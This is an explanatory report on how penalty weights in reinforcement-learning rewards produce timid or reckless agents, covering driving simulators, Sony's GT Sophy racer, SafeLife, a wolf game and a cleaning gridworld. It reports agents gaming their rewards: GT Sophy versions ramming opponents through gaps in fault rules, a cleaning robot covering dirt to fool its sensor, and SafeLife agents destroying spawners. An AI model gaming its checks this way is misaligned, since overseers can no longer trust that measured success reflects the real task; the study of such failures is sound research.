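If the program can reach the goal only by colliding once, it scores higher by colliding than by missing the goal. In training, the program also discounted later points by 1% per step, so the goal's discounted value exceeds the 0.75 points lost in the collision only if the goal is at most 28 steps (2.8 seconds) away at the moment of impact.

The agents rarely crashed despite these numbers. In 10,000 scenes that they had not seen in training, an average of 99.8% of agents per scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Many of these agents started right beside their goals and hardly had to drive. Cornelisse and colleagues put the collision rate at 0.5% without those agents. They compare this with two of the best models that learn by imitating recorded drivers. Simulated cars controlled by those models collided in 5 to 6% of scenes.

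This is probably because a collision was seldom useful. The human driver in the recording had reached the same spot within 9 seconds, so the agent could almost always get there without a collision, and the reward for doing so was four times the reward for arriving with one. The audit compares crashing with staying parked, but an agent can usually do better than both by arriving without a collision. A low penalty becomes dangerous when that option is missing or hard to find.

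Some of the remaining failures are consistent with a collision penalty that was too low. Agents with distant goals had to hurry to arrive before the time limit. They tried to squeeze past other cars and through narrow lanes, and they collided more often than agents with nearby goals. The results include no comparison with a higher collision weight, so the cause could equally be that these scenes were harder to drive.

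An agent can also have a low collision rate per scene and still drive unsafely. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their agents crash about once every 30 minutes, which would be once every 20 km at an average of 40 km/h. For human drivers, they cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, or one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, where traffic is harder. The simulator counts any contact between two cars as a crash, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but still very large.

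### Cars that stopped moving

The same project describes the opposite failure, a penalty that is too high. An untrained agent acts at random, and in most scenes it is far more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal. If the episode continues after a collision, the penalties add up. The agent then learns to expect bad results from nearly every action, including acceleration, and takes those actions less often. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that agents can end up freezing on the road instead of heading for the goal. A 0.75-point penalty can therefore be too high for an untrained agent, yet low enough that a skilled agent can still score higher by colliding.

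They suggest having agents try more random actions early on, so that they also experience enough successes. Another option is to remove an agent from the scene when it collides, without subtracting any reward. Early returns are then mostly 0 instead of negative, and once an agent reaches its goal by chance, training makes the successful actions more frequent. This advice comes from an appendix on practical experience, which doesn't report how many agents froze.

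*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) simulates several cars at a junction without traffic lights. After a collision, the car that should have given way loses a large fixed number of points. According to the paper, without intervention the policy would end up braking to a standstill to prevent collisions.

They left the crash penalty in place and introduced a minimum speed. At every moment, the program calculates how fast the car could be going and still stop gently, at 1 metre per second squared, before the stop line or the car ahead:

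minimum speed = √(2 × 1 × distance to the stopping point)

The minimum speed can't exceed the maximum speed for that spot. At 50 metres from the stop line, the minimum is 10 metres per second, and at 8 metres it is 4. A car with the right of way has to consider only the car ahead. The rule discourages stopping without a reason but doesn't penalise the car for slowing down behind others. A simple penalty for low speed would have punished that too, and might have pushed cars into the junction.

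A weak reward for the task can also cause paralysis. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a reward function with separate penalties for nearby obstacles, lane changes, acceleration and departures from a desired speed. According to the paper, the car may crawl or stay still if the weight on the desired speed is too small. Lowering that weight has much the same effect as raising all the others, so there is no way to tell which weight is wrong.

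### A parking agent that idled on the road

In *Optimal Reward Shaping*, Özkaya and Gauger (2026) describe the failures caused by both low and high crash penalties in a single task. A simulated car had to park between two stationary cars while another car passed on the road. They call an agent paralysed by a heavy crash penalty a "cautious coward".

An automated search chose 14 numbers at once. Eleven were for the reward, including a crash penalty between 0 and 50 points, and three were for the learning algorithm. Each candidate set got a full training run of 10 million steps, followed by 1,000 test drives scored from 0 to 100. Candidates spread across the search range averaged 26.7, and the best set found scored 95.6.

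Some of the poorly tuned agents idled on the open road or drifted away from the parking space. Özkaya and Gauger attribute this to a crash penalty that outweighed the reward for parking. Other agents entered the parking lane and then got stuck, making tiny movements back and forth without straightening the car.

The study describes these behaviours but does not measure how often they occurred. The frequency can't be worked out from the average score, because a crash scores 0 and so does any car that sticks out of the parking lane by 100 pixels or more, which includes any car standing entirely on the road. An average of 26.7 could therefore come from timid agents, reckless agents or a mixture. Özkaya and Gauger do report that the poorly tuned agent in their comparison often reached the 500-step limit, which is consistent with stalling.

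The cause is uncertain too. All 14 numbers varied together, including the learning rate and the amount of random exploration, and the paper does not list the winning values. It also gives two incompatible scales for the parking reward. In one place, the multiplier for a successful park is 1, which caps the reward at 100 points. In the list of search ranges, the multiplier runs from 50 to 300, which would make the reward thousands of points. A 50-point crash penalty could deter an agent on the smaller scale but would hardly matter on the larger one.

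The cars' jittering in the parking lane may have had little to do with the crash penalty. Özkaya and Gauger blame a badly scaled penalty for standing at an angle, together with a bonus that the car received at every step for being in the lane. The bonus was at most 1 point per step, so a car that stayed in the lane for a whole episode could collect nearly 500 points, or about 100 after discounting. Parking properly ended the episode and, on the smaller scale, earned at most 100 points, so the agent would have had little reason to finish.

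### When holding a good lane position paid better than driving

The clearest measurements of a driving agent that stopped driving come from *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which retrained an older agent called Roach in the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward is the sum of several terms, including points for the right speed, position and heading, as set by a hand-written driving program. The benchmark's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

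The researchers varied the *mini-batch size*, the number of recorded driving steps used in each update to the policy. Over five seeds per size, agents trained on Roach's reward had an average driving score of 34 with 256 steps (standard deviation 7) and 2 with 1,024 steps (standard deviation 2).

The agents with a score of 2 had learned to stay still on many routes. A stationary car earned good position and heading rewards and lost only part of the speed reward. Near the end of training the agents began to accelerate, but they hadn't yet learned to steer.

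Both sets of runs used the same reward weights, so the weights can't fully explain why agents stood still. The runs that scored 34 show that a much better policy was possible under the same reward. Training with larger batches failed to find it, possibly because averaging over more data removes the random variation that would otherwise help an agent get unstuck from a poor policy such as standing still. The reward for good position and heading made standing still attractive, and the researchers do not blame the crash penalty.

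Jaeger and colleagues saw a related habit at traffic lights, which also didn't involve a crash penalty. Roach's reward function rewards a car for standing still at a red light, because the right speed is then zero. Lights in CARLA are red for long periods and green for short ones, so some agents learned to wait through the green and collect the reward for the next red. In many runs the agents eventually stopped doing this, but the finished agents still slowed down as they approached green lights.

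Their replacement pays almost entirely for progress:

reward = route completed in this step × soft penalties − T

Route completion is a percentage, so an agent can earn at most 100 points per route. Each soft penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 for a lesser fault such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and deducts T = 1 point, while T is 0 for all other endings. T is deliberately small so that an agent early in training doesn't lose points for starting to drive.

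With 256 steps per adjustment, this simpler reward did worse than Roach's, with a driving score of 21. With 1,024 steps, it reached 38. The score rose to 64 in a larger run with 300 million driving steps and some further changes. That agent had 0.36 collisions with other vehicles on the benchmark's measure, compared with 2.42 for the original Roach. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the new agent also had 30 times as much training data and different learning settings.

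The new reward would fail the first test by Knox and colleagues, because a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 points and staying parked scores 0. It still strongly discourages crashing, since the agent then loses the 50 points for the rest of the route as well as the 1-point penalty, a total of 51 points.

This deterrent shrinks as the car approaches its destination. A crash loses the agent 11 points after 90% of the route, and 2 points after 99%. Jaeger and colleagues faced the extreme case when they moved the agent to nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Every episode there lasts 15 seconds, so a car that completed its route early had no more progress to earn. They added a small constant reward for every moment without a serious infraction, so that the agent would still lose reward if it crashed.

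## How did Sony's racing agent become too timid, then too aggressive, and how was it repaired?

Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, is a reinforcement learning agent that drives in the Gran Turismo racing games. Sony AI developed it with the games' maker, Polyphony Digital, to beat the best human players. During development, the agent gave way to opponents for no good reason, later rammed them, and was timid again in its first public race.

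Some contact is acceptable in racing, unlike on the road. Small accidental bumps are common, and human judges called stewards decide which ones deserve a penalty. Drivers who push others aside risk disqualification, but they can't win by always yielding, so the collision penalty has to be low enough that the agent still takes some risks.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished agent's reward as a weighted sum of eight terms. The main one gives points for each metre of progress along the track. Three others subtract points for leaving the track, hitting a wall and letting the tyres slide. A passing bonus gives points for each metre gained on a nearby opponent and subtracts them for each metre lost. The remaining three terms penalise collisions with other cars.

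The passing bonus was itself a fix for timidity. An agent rewarded only for progress learned to follow a fast opponent, because following earned plenty of points without risking a collision. Raising the reward for passing made that risk worthwhile.

### One penalty for every collision

The early agents lost points for any collision, whoever caused it. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that in the first tests against some of Polyphony Digital's best racers, the agents sometimes braked near opponents or gave way when one approached. Human racers could have exploited this by driving at the agents.

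An agent can avoid causing collisions by driving well, but it can avoid being hit by others only by keeping its distance. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. Against both human players and the game's built-in drivers, this agent pulled off to the side, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

The agent was only partly paralyzed. It stopped competing with other cars but kept driving, because it still earned points for progress on an empty track.

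The finished agent's passing bonus suggests why pulling over can score well, although the early agents may not have had the same bonus. The bonus counts only opponents between 20 metres behind the agent and 40 metres ahead of it, so a passing car stops affecting it after crossing those 60 metres. An agent that lets a car by therefore loses about 60 metres' worth of points, plus the progress it misses while it waits. If it stays in the pack, it risks collision penalties for the rest of the race, so pulling over scores higher when the penalty is large enough.

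The article gives no weights for these agents, but it reports that the penalty was increased, describes the behaviour that followed and links the two. The researchers confirmed the pattern in their replies to reviewers, published in Nature's *Peer Review File*. They write that an agent with too strong a collision penalty avoids passing and leaves its driving line to get out of opponents' way.

### Rules about blame

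The team then tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. The game detected when two cars touched but not whose fault it was, and the racing rules leave much to the stewards' judgement. Sony AI considered training a separate program to assign blame, but it had too few examples of collisions where the driver at fault was known. The engineers instead wrote rules by hand, based on the examples they had and conversations with stewards.

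Every version of the rules had gaps, and the agents found ways to hit opponents that did not count as their fault, so they lost no points. As the researchers tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

This was a loophole rather than an underpriced penalty, so a higher weight would not have helped.

Sony AI does not describe individual gaps, but a fault rule in the finished reward function shows how one can arise. On a straight, the agent is considered at fault if it runs into the back of an opponent or sideswipes one. If the agent instead pulls in front of a faster car and brakes, and the opponent hits it from behind, the agent is not at fault under the rule, though a steward might blame it.

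### The test before the July race

Sony AI had arranged a public event for 2 July 2021, in which four copies of GT Sophy would race four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. Shortly before the event, the company tested its latest agents against expert players at Polyphony Digital. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when others tried to pass. The players warned that driving like this would get the agents thrown out of the event.

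Accounts differ on how long before the event the test took place. The 2022 article gives just over a week, and Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) gives a week. Peter Wurman, who led the project, remembered it as two weeks in an interview with Digital Trends, *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer sportsmanlike conduct*.

Whether the team had one week or two affects how many repairs it could have tried. Wurman and colleagues report that training an agent to race in traffic took 7 to 12 days. If the July agents took that long, one week would have allowed at most one batch, while two weeks might have allowed a second attempt.

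The team may have found the problem late because the agents practised against other programs. Wurman told Digital Trends that such races don't really show whether an agent is ready for the variety of human driving styles. The agents' total reward would not have revealed the problem either, since they lost no points for collisions that the rules missed.

### Three penalties instead of one

For the July event, the team brought back a small penalty for any collision and added larger ones for the worst kinds. Wurman and colleagues give the formulas for the version that raced in October. The program calculates three terms at every step, ten times per second:

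- any-collision term = −1 if the agent is in a collision with another car, otherwise 0
- rear-end term = −(relative speed)² for each car that the agent hits while that car is ahead of it, otherwise 0
- unsporting-collision term = −1 if the collision meets the definition below, otherwise 0

collision score = w₁ × any-collision + w₂ × rear-end + w₃ × unsporting-collision

The relative speed is the size of the difference between the two cars' velocities, including their directions. A collision is unsporting if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes an opponent on a straight, or if it collides in a curve and the cause was not an opponent hitting it from behind. The team used this third term only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. The table shows which terms apply there:

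| Collision | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs into the car ahead on a straight | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent sideswipes a car on a straight | yes | only if that car is ahead | yes |
| Opponent runs into the back of the agent | yes | no | no |
| Any other collision in a curve | yes | only if the other car is ahead | yes |

The rear-end penalty increases with the severity of the impact. Hitting a car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second incurs a penalty 25 times as large as hitting it at 2 metres per second.

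At Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, the agents had particular trouble learning to avoid collisions. Raising the penalty for all collisions again made them very timid, so the team added the third term, an extra penalty only for collisions that were probably the agent's fault.

An example with invented numbers shows why splitting the penalty can work where no single weight does. Suppose racing close to opponents earns 6 points more than hanging back, but opponents bump the agent twice per race. Shoving a rival aside earns 5 points more and causes one further collision. A single penalty per collision has to exceed 5 points to stop the shove, but it also has to stay below 3, or the two bumps will lose more points than close racing earns.

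Now suppose the agent loses 1 point for any collision and another 5 if it is at fault. It loses 2 points for the two bumps, so racing close still gains points overall. It earns 5 points from the shove but loses 6, so shoving leaves it worse off.

Sony AI credits the any-collision penalty with keeping the agent from finding loopholes, but a small penalty can't close all of them. In the example, the agent would lose 1 point for a shove that the fault rule missed and still gain 5. The published formula partly fixes this by applying the penalty at every step. If the game keeps registering contact while the cars touch, the agent loses 6 points for a 0.6-second shove but only 1 for a brief touch, so it could still gain more than it loses from short hits.

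Squaring the speed also made the penalties for fast impacts so large that they destabilized the training of the agent's return predictions. To reduce this instability, the researchers limited how far any one update could change the prediction network. A billion-point crash penalty would cause the same kind of noise, but more severely.

They had met the same difficulty with the penalty for leaving the track. On two tracks, it was the time off the track multiplied by the square of the speed in km/h. At 300 km/h, a tenth of a second off the track would therefore cost 9,000 points before weighting. For Sarthe, the team multiplied by the speed alone, which lowers the figure to 30, and doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes. (A chicane is a tight sequence of bends that drivers are tempted to cut across.)

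This penalty did not slow the agent down, since staying on the track is also part of driving fast. In solo laps of Lago Maggiore, averaged over five seeds, agents trained with the penalty took 114.47 seconds and stayed within track limits on 98% of laps, while agents trained without it took 115.07 seconds and stayed within them on 90%.

The team chose its weights by hand and used a separate set for each track. It could not run large sweeps to tune them. The researchers told Nature's reviewers that each experiment occupied 10 to 20 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days, so they set many training parameters by trial and error or in limited sweeps.

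### The races in July and October

The repaired agents were not disqualified in the three July races. They received two collision penalties and one warning, while the human drivers received one collision penalty. These counts are too small to show which team drove more cleanly, and nobody published a count from the internal test for comparison. The main evidence that the repair worked in July is that the agents could now finish an event from which expert players had expected them to be disqualified.

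The humans won by 86 points to 70. GT Sophy cars had won the first two races, and their team led by 40 to 38 before the last race at Sarthe, where points counted double. The humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh there.

Michael Spranger, a Sony AI executive, told Digital Trends that the agents lost because they were too timid. The 2026 retrospective blames weak tactics against several cars at high speed. A fuller analysis appears in Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022), which names three problems at Sarthe:

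- **A spin.** Each agent had one policy for driving alone and another for traffic. One car switched policies in the middle of a corner, at a speed the traffic policy could not handle, and spun off the track.
- **Slow pursuit.** The agents drove too slowly when an opponent was about 40 to 80 metres ahead. The best-placed agent followed the second-placed human by roughly a second for most of the race. At 250 km/h, a second is about 70 metres, so it was stuck in exactly that range.
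- **Braking under pressure.** On the last lap, one agent overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked when he attacked and let him back through.

The researchers also told Nature's reviewers that the agents made poor starts. Timidity therefore explains much of the defeat but not all of it.

The analysis attributes the timidity to gaps in the agents' training experience rather than to the collision penalties. In training, the agents had seldom met cars at the distances where they slowed down. They relied on an input that showed only whether a car was within 75 metres, and reacted to a distant car much as they would to a close one. They also had little practice at defending a position, because their training opponents could not catch up after falling behind.

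The penalties probably still contributed to the agent's caution, since without a penalty for collisions, an agent would have little reason to slow down near another car. Lack of experience then led the agent to apply that caution in the wrong places. A lower penalty might have made the agent less cautious, but it would also have given it less reason to avoid ramming other cars.

The team had 111 days before a rematch. It merged the two policies into one larger network, removed the misleading input, trained the agents to close gaps of 30 to 70 metres, and gave them better opponents. It also added tests to reject agents that slowed down for distant cars or braked when an opponent tried to pass. It changed the rewards only slightly.

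By 21 October 2021, GT Sophy had become much more competitive, winning that day by 104 points to 52 and taking the top two places in every race, but it still made illegal contact. At Sarthe, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

Starts at Sarthe remained difficult because eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a narrow chicane, and starts against human drivers always involved some bumping. After trying many versions of the reward function, the team chose one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest. The leading agent still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered and won. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, the agents used the starting policy for the whole race, with similar results.

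The team doubled the off-track penalty in the last chicane and switched off the passing bonus there to discourage overtaking. They told Nature's reviewers that an agent still sometimes tried to pass in the chicane and received a penalty, although it could have passed more safely later.

### Same penalties, different opponents

After the October race, Wurman and colleagues reported which parts of the training had mattered. To test the collision penalties, they compared agents trained with the full October set, without the any-collision penalty, and with no collision penalties at all. Four copies of each agent raced four copies of the October agent at Sarthe. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that stewards might punish, and averaged each result over ten races of seven laps.

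The agents became clearly more aggressive as penalties were removed, and test drivers and stewards judged both versions with fewer penalties much too unsporting. This is good evidence that the small penalty for any collision helped restrain the agent, in addition to the stricter penalties. But the experiment only switched penalties on and off, so it does not show how far their weights could have changed before the agent became too timid or too aggressive again.

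A second experiment varied the training opponents. The researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the October agent in the same way. The two teams in a race share 39 points, so 19.5 each is a tie.

| Training opponents | Result against the October agent |
|---|---|
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Highest team scores, fewest questionable collisions |
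| Built-in drivers only | Middling team scores, many collisions |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Uncompetitive; avoided opponents |

The choice of opponents alone produced results that resemble both failures. Agents that trained against aggressive drivers learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away. Such opponents add violations that the agent can't prevent, so a penalty weight that suits cleaner racing becomes too high in terms of the earlier thresholds.

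The agents that had raced only against built-in drivers collided often, and this is harder to interpret. Wurman and colleagues say that these agents learned to be too aggressive. Sony AI's article says that they had not met enough variety to learn to drive around other kinds of opponent. We can't tell from a count of collisions whether an agent shoved deliberately or misjudged a gap. A higher penalty might stop deliberate shoving, but misjudged gaps call for more varied practice.

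### Why the old penalty no longer caused timidity

The any-collision penalty had made the early agents timid, but the October agents raced confidently with such a penalty. Sony AI attributes the change to better training opponents and to better driving around other cars, which raises the upper threshold.

Part of the added skill came from better information about opponents. One early design measured distance along as many as two dozen virtual rays from the agent's car. The agent could not detect a car that fell between two rays, and the rays did not directly encode how fast a car was moving. It is safer for an agent to hang back when it can't tell whether the car ahead is braking.

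A later design divided the area around the agent into a grid, but the grid could miss a car when two shared a cell, and the agent's predictions jumped when a car crossed from one cell to the next. The final version listed up to seven cars ahead and seven behind, with details such as each car's position, velocity and acceleration. Larger networks, better algorithms and practice in specific race situations also helped.

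Sony AI published an interactive chart of the October agent's predictions at a moment when it was beside an opponent on a straight. Moving the agent closer to the other car hardly changes its preference for driving straight ahead, but steering into the opponent sharply lowers the predicted return. Unlike the early agents, which avoided being near other cars, this one avoided the action that would cause a collision.

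The explanation is plausible, and the experiment with different opponents supports half of it. But nobody reports retraining a skilled agent with the same penalty that made the early agents timid. Sony AI calls the later any-collision penalty small but doesn't say how large the earlier one was, so a lower penalty may also have contributed. Raising the any-collision penalty at Sarthe still produced very timid agents, so the penalty could be too high even for skilled agents.

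### Can a language model find the balance?

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could replace the hand-tuning. They asked it for reward functions that would make an agent win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The model wrote the terms and chose their weights. After each of four rounds of training, another model picked the best agent, and one of the researchers commented on its driving to guide the next round.

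Each agent started last in races against 19 built-in drivers. The researchers measured how long it was in contact with other cars and how long it spent off the track. They set limits on both times at the worst values among five GT Sophy agents, and counted an agent that exceeded them as finishing last.

The final agents from all ten repetitions stayed within the limits, and three of them had better average finishing positions than GT Sophy. When a language model gave the comments instead of a person, only three of ten stayed within the limits. Human judgement had also helped earlier, when Polyphony Digital's players spotted the ramming.

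The weights also seem to have mattered a great deal. When Ma and colleagues adjusted only the weights of the generated reward functions to match one whose agent had beaten GT Sophy, the match became almost perfect. The functions therefore had much the same components and differed mainly in their weights. The researchers suggest better weight tuning as a way to produce strong agents more reliably.

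Their contact limit is a rough substitute for a steward. It counts all time in contact, so collisions that opponents cause count against the agent, as they did under Sony's first penalty.

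## What happened in other games as the penalty was raised?

Sony's first collision penalty took points from its racing agent for bumps other drivers caused. The penalty in SafeLife, a puzzle game for testing whether agents can do a task without damaging their surroundings, had a similar flaw. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* and trained agents at up to five penalty weights per task.

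SafeLife follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which runs without a player on a grid of living and dead cells. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all others stay as they are. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. The cells around the agent freeze, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out.

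The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates in a blue goal square, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit. It loses the 3 points for a goal square if the living cell there later disappears. Green patterns often lie in the way. They don't affect the reward, so an agent without a safety penalty has no reason to spare them.

The safety penalty subtracts a fixed number of points for every cell that differs from its state at the start of the level. The agent gets the points back if the cell returns to that state. Goal cells and the agent's own cell don't count. Wainwright and Eckersley raised the penalty's weight slowly to its full value during training, so the agents already had a penalty curriculum.

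The final test measured damage more carefully than the training penalty did. After the agent has finished, a program runs the board for another 1,000 steps, does the same with a copy in which the agent never acted, and compares the two. This mostly cancels out changes that would have happened anyway. The training penalty counts all of those changes, but it takes little computation and doesn't require simulating a board without the agent.

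Other reference points have problems too. A penalty could compare each step with what would happen if the agent stopped acting at that moment. Wainwright and Eckersley note that a driving agent might then conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

### Four tasks at four weights

Each table entry gives the share of the task the agent completed, followed by the damage to green patterns, where 0 means none. "Still" boards don't change unless the agent disturbs them. "Random" boards also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells.

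| Task | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, still board | 48%, 0.35 | 48%, 0.33 | 42%, 0.21 | 26%, 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, still board | 76%, 0.27 | 70%, 0.21 | 70%, 0.19 | 49%, 0.12 |
| Create patterns, random board | 48%, 0.27 | 39%, 0.22 | 29%, 0.23 | 3%, 0.07 |
| Remove patterns, random board | 76%, 0.28 | 70%, 0.23 | 29%, 0.10 | 1%, 0.01 |

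On still boards, a penalty weight of 1 was a reasonable compromise, although Wainwright and Eckersley call the agents' safety at that weight "still quite poor". At 1.5, the creation agent used an average of 980 of its 1,000 steps, compared with 499 without a penalty. It could rarely leave early because the exit opens only after the agent has done half the task. A weight of 2 gave much the same results as 1.5.

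The rewards may explain why a higher weight didn't teach the agent to build without doing damage. If filling a blue square destroys one green cell, the agent gains 3 points and loses points equal to the weight, so the weight has to exceed 3 to deter it. But even at half that weight, the agent completed only about a quarter of the task. The actual damage per blue square varied, because a disturbed pattern can spread or collapse and change many cells.

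Each result comes from a single trained agent, which played each of 100 levels ten times. The experiment therefore shows how results vary between levels but not between training seeds. Small differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance, but the drop from 76% to 1% in the last row is less likely to be.

SafeLife agents could also get stuck without any safety penalty. An agent loses its points when a pattern collapses, but cells near the agent freeze, so it can protect its points by standing next to the pattern. Agents often did this when the discount factor was low, because points they could earn elsewhere then counted little against the immediate loss. When the discount factor was high, the later loss of points nearly cancelled out the gain from creating a pattern, so agents had little incentive to create anything. Wainwright and Eckersley settled on a discount factor of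 0.97.

### Losing points for changes the agent did not cause

On random boards, the spawners produce new cells whatever the agent does, and each new cell lowers the agent's score. These deductions make every level less rewarding, much as aggressive opponents made close racing less rewarding for Sony's agents. The deductions also vary at random, which makes it harder for the training program to detect the reward for doing the task.

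At an intermediate penalty weight of 0.5, the removal agent still removed 70% of the red cells, but it took 988 steps instead of 131. Wainwright and Eckersley say that the deductions discouraged agents from starting new levels. During training, an agent that reached the exit went straight to the next level, where it would soon lose more points, so it had a reason to stay on the current level, the opposite of the early-ending effect.

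The agent could also win points back by destroying the yellow cells. Damage to the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 without a penalty to 0.91 at a penalty weight of 0.5. An untouched random pattern scores about 0.1 because no two random runs are identical. Wainwright and Eckersley write that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns.

With the penalty at 1.5, the agent was almost completely paralyzed on the same task and did only 1% of it. Damage was 0.01 for green patterns and 0.11 for yellow ones, about the same as for an agent that did nothing.

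### When doing nothing gets the best score

SafeLife's developers also ran weight sweeps that they describe in their article for Weights & Biases. They combined performance and safety in one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length / 1,000) − 200 × side effects

Length is the number of steps the agent used. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, because it earns no reward, saves no time and causes no damage. In pattern creation on random boards, every agent in the sweep scored below 0. Some earned moderately high rewards and others caused little damage, but none did both. The developers suggest that a safe agent may have to stop when the task is half done.

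The 2019 averages give a similar picture when the same formula is applied to them, counting only damage to green patterns:

| Task | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, still board | −21 | −19 | −5 | −6 |
| Remove patterns, still board | 26 | 33 | 36 | 24 |
| Create patterns, random board | −15 | −15 | −24 | −12 |
| Remove patterns, random board | 23 | 7 | 2 | −1 |

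Only on still boards did a penalty clearly help. For removal on random boards, the best agent was the one without a penalty.

The scores depend on another chosen weight, the 200 points per unit of damage. If it were 100, the creation agents trained without a penalty would score about 14 on still boards and 12 on random ones. Whether they did worse than an agent that did nothing therefore depends partly on how much one values a green pattern.

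In the developers' sweep of penalty weights for pattern removal, agents became paralyzed above a weight of about 0.35, as described at the start of this report. Smaller weights made little difference to performance or safety, and just above the threshold the agents were worse at the task but no safer. In the 2019 experiment, however, the agent still removed 70% of the red cells at a weight of 0.5. The threshold probably depends on details of training as well as on the game, so even another SafeLife project could not safely reuse the number.

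### Fragile and robust patterns

In the third task, navigation, the agent only has to reach the exit. One region of each level contains green patterns that repeat in a cycle, and another contains random yellow patterns. The green patterns usually collapse or spread chaotically if the agent walks through or next to them. The yellow patterns soon grow back, so a safe agent should go through the yellow region.

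| Weight | Levels completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

In these 2019 results, even a penalty weight of 0.1 almost entirely stopped the agent from finding the exit, and the damage didn't fall. Reaching the exit earns only 1 point, so ten changed cells cancel it out at that weight. Both regions also change on their own, so an agent can lose that much by standing still. The task was hard even without a penalty, because the agent had no memory and could get stuck in loops at obstacles.

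In the developers' sweep for Weights & Biases, larger penalty weights tended to reduce the damage, but it remained substantial. No weight produced an agent that reliably took the yellow route. Raising the discount factor, which the developers had hoped would help the agent find distant exits, made little difference.

The agents did not learn to tell the two kinds of pattern apart, and the penalty did little to help. Stepping into either kind has similar effects at first, and the difference appears only later, when the yellow pattern has regrown and the green one has not. Even then, the regrown yellow cells rarely match their original arrangement, so they are still penalised as changes. A higher weight increases the penalty for both routes without favouring the yellow one.

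A penalty for green cells alone would favour it. Wainwright and Eckersley rule this out as cheating, because the game is meant to test whether an agent can avoid damage that its designers didn't list in advance. The failure in navigation is therefore evidence against this general-purpose penalty, but weaker evidence about penalties for a violation that designers can name, such as a collision.

Later researchers tried other ways to define or use the safety signal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested agents that try to preserve their ability to earn an auxiliary reward. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) kept SafeLife's signal but used it to train a separate safety agent instead of subtracting it directly from the reward.

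### A wolf that ran into a boulder

A wolf-and-sheep game that went viral in China is a simpler example of the early-ending effect, though the evidence is second-hand. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a post in the ChinAI newsletter, summarises a Chinese article that quotes one of the game's designers. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for hitting a boulder and 0.1 points for each second that passed. After 20,000 rounds of training, it had learned to kill itself by running into the boulder. An immediate crash scores −1, while a 20-second chase that catches nothing scores −2. But a catch after 20 seconds scores 8, so chasing is better for a wolf that succeeds in more than one such chase in ten. The designer mainly blamed too little training, and the wolf did eventually learn to catch sheep. If the rewards stayed the same, the boulder penalty was too low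 while the wolf rarely caught sheep but adequate once it had learned to hunt.

### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes another small game, in which a simulated robot learned to cover dirt instead of removing it. The robot moves on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It is supposed to vacuum up the dirt and carry it to a bin, one load at a time. It earns 1 point whenever a sensor stops detecting dirt on a square, whether the robot has picked up the dirt or covered it with a rug. Emptying the load into the bin earns nothing.

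The first agent trained for 500 episodes without a safety penalty. In the final test, it covered two dirty squares and delivered nothing to the bin. There was no penalty for covering dirt, and the sensor gave the same reading for a clean square and a covered one. The failure therefore came from a missing penalty and a loophole in the task reward, not from a badly set weight.

Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent covered dirt, and 2 points if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering a square earned 1 point, so it now lost 1 point overall. The second agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. Any penalty above 1 would have made covering a net loss, while a penalty of 0.5 would have been too low because covering would still have gained points. Osei tested only penalties of 0 and 2, so the experiment does not show how behaviour changes between them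 or at what penalty the agent would stop cleaning.

The penalty also wasn't the only change. The second agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's cleaning results fell back towards those of the first agent, so the penalty alone may not have been enough to teach it to deliver dirt. The comparison also uses only one test run per agent, on a single layout.

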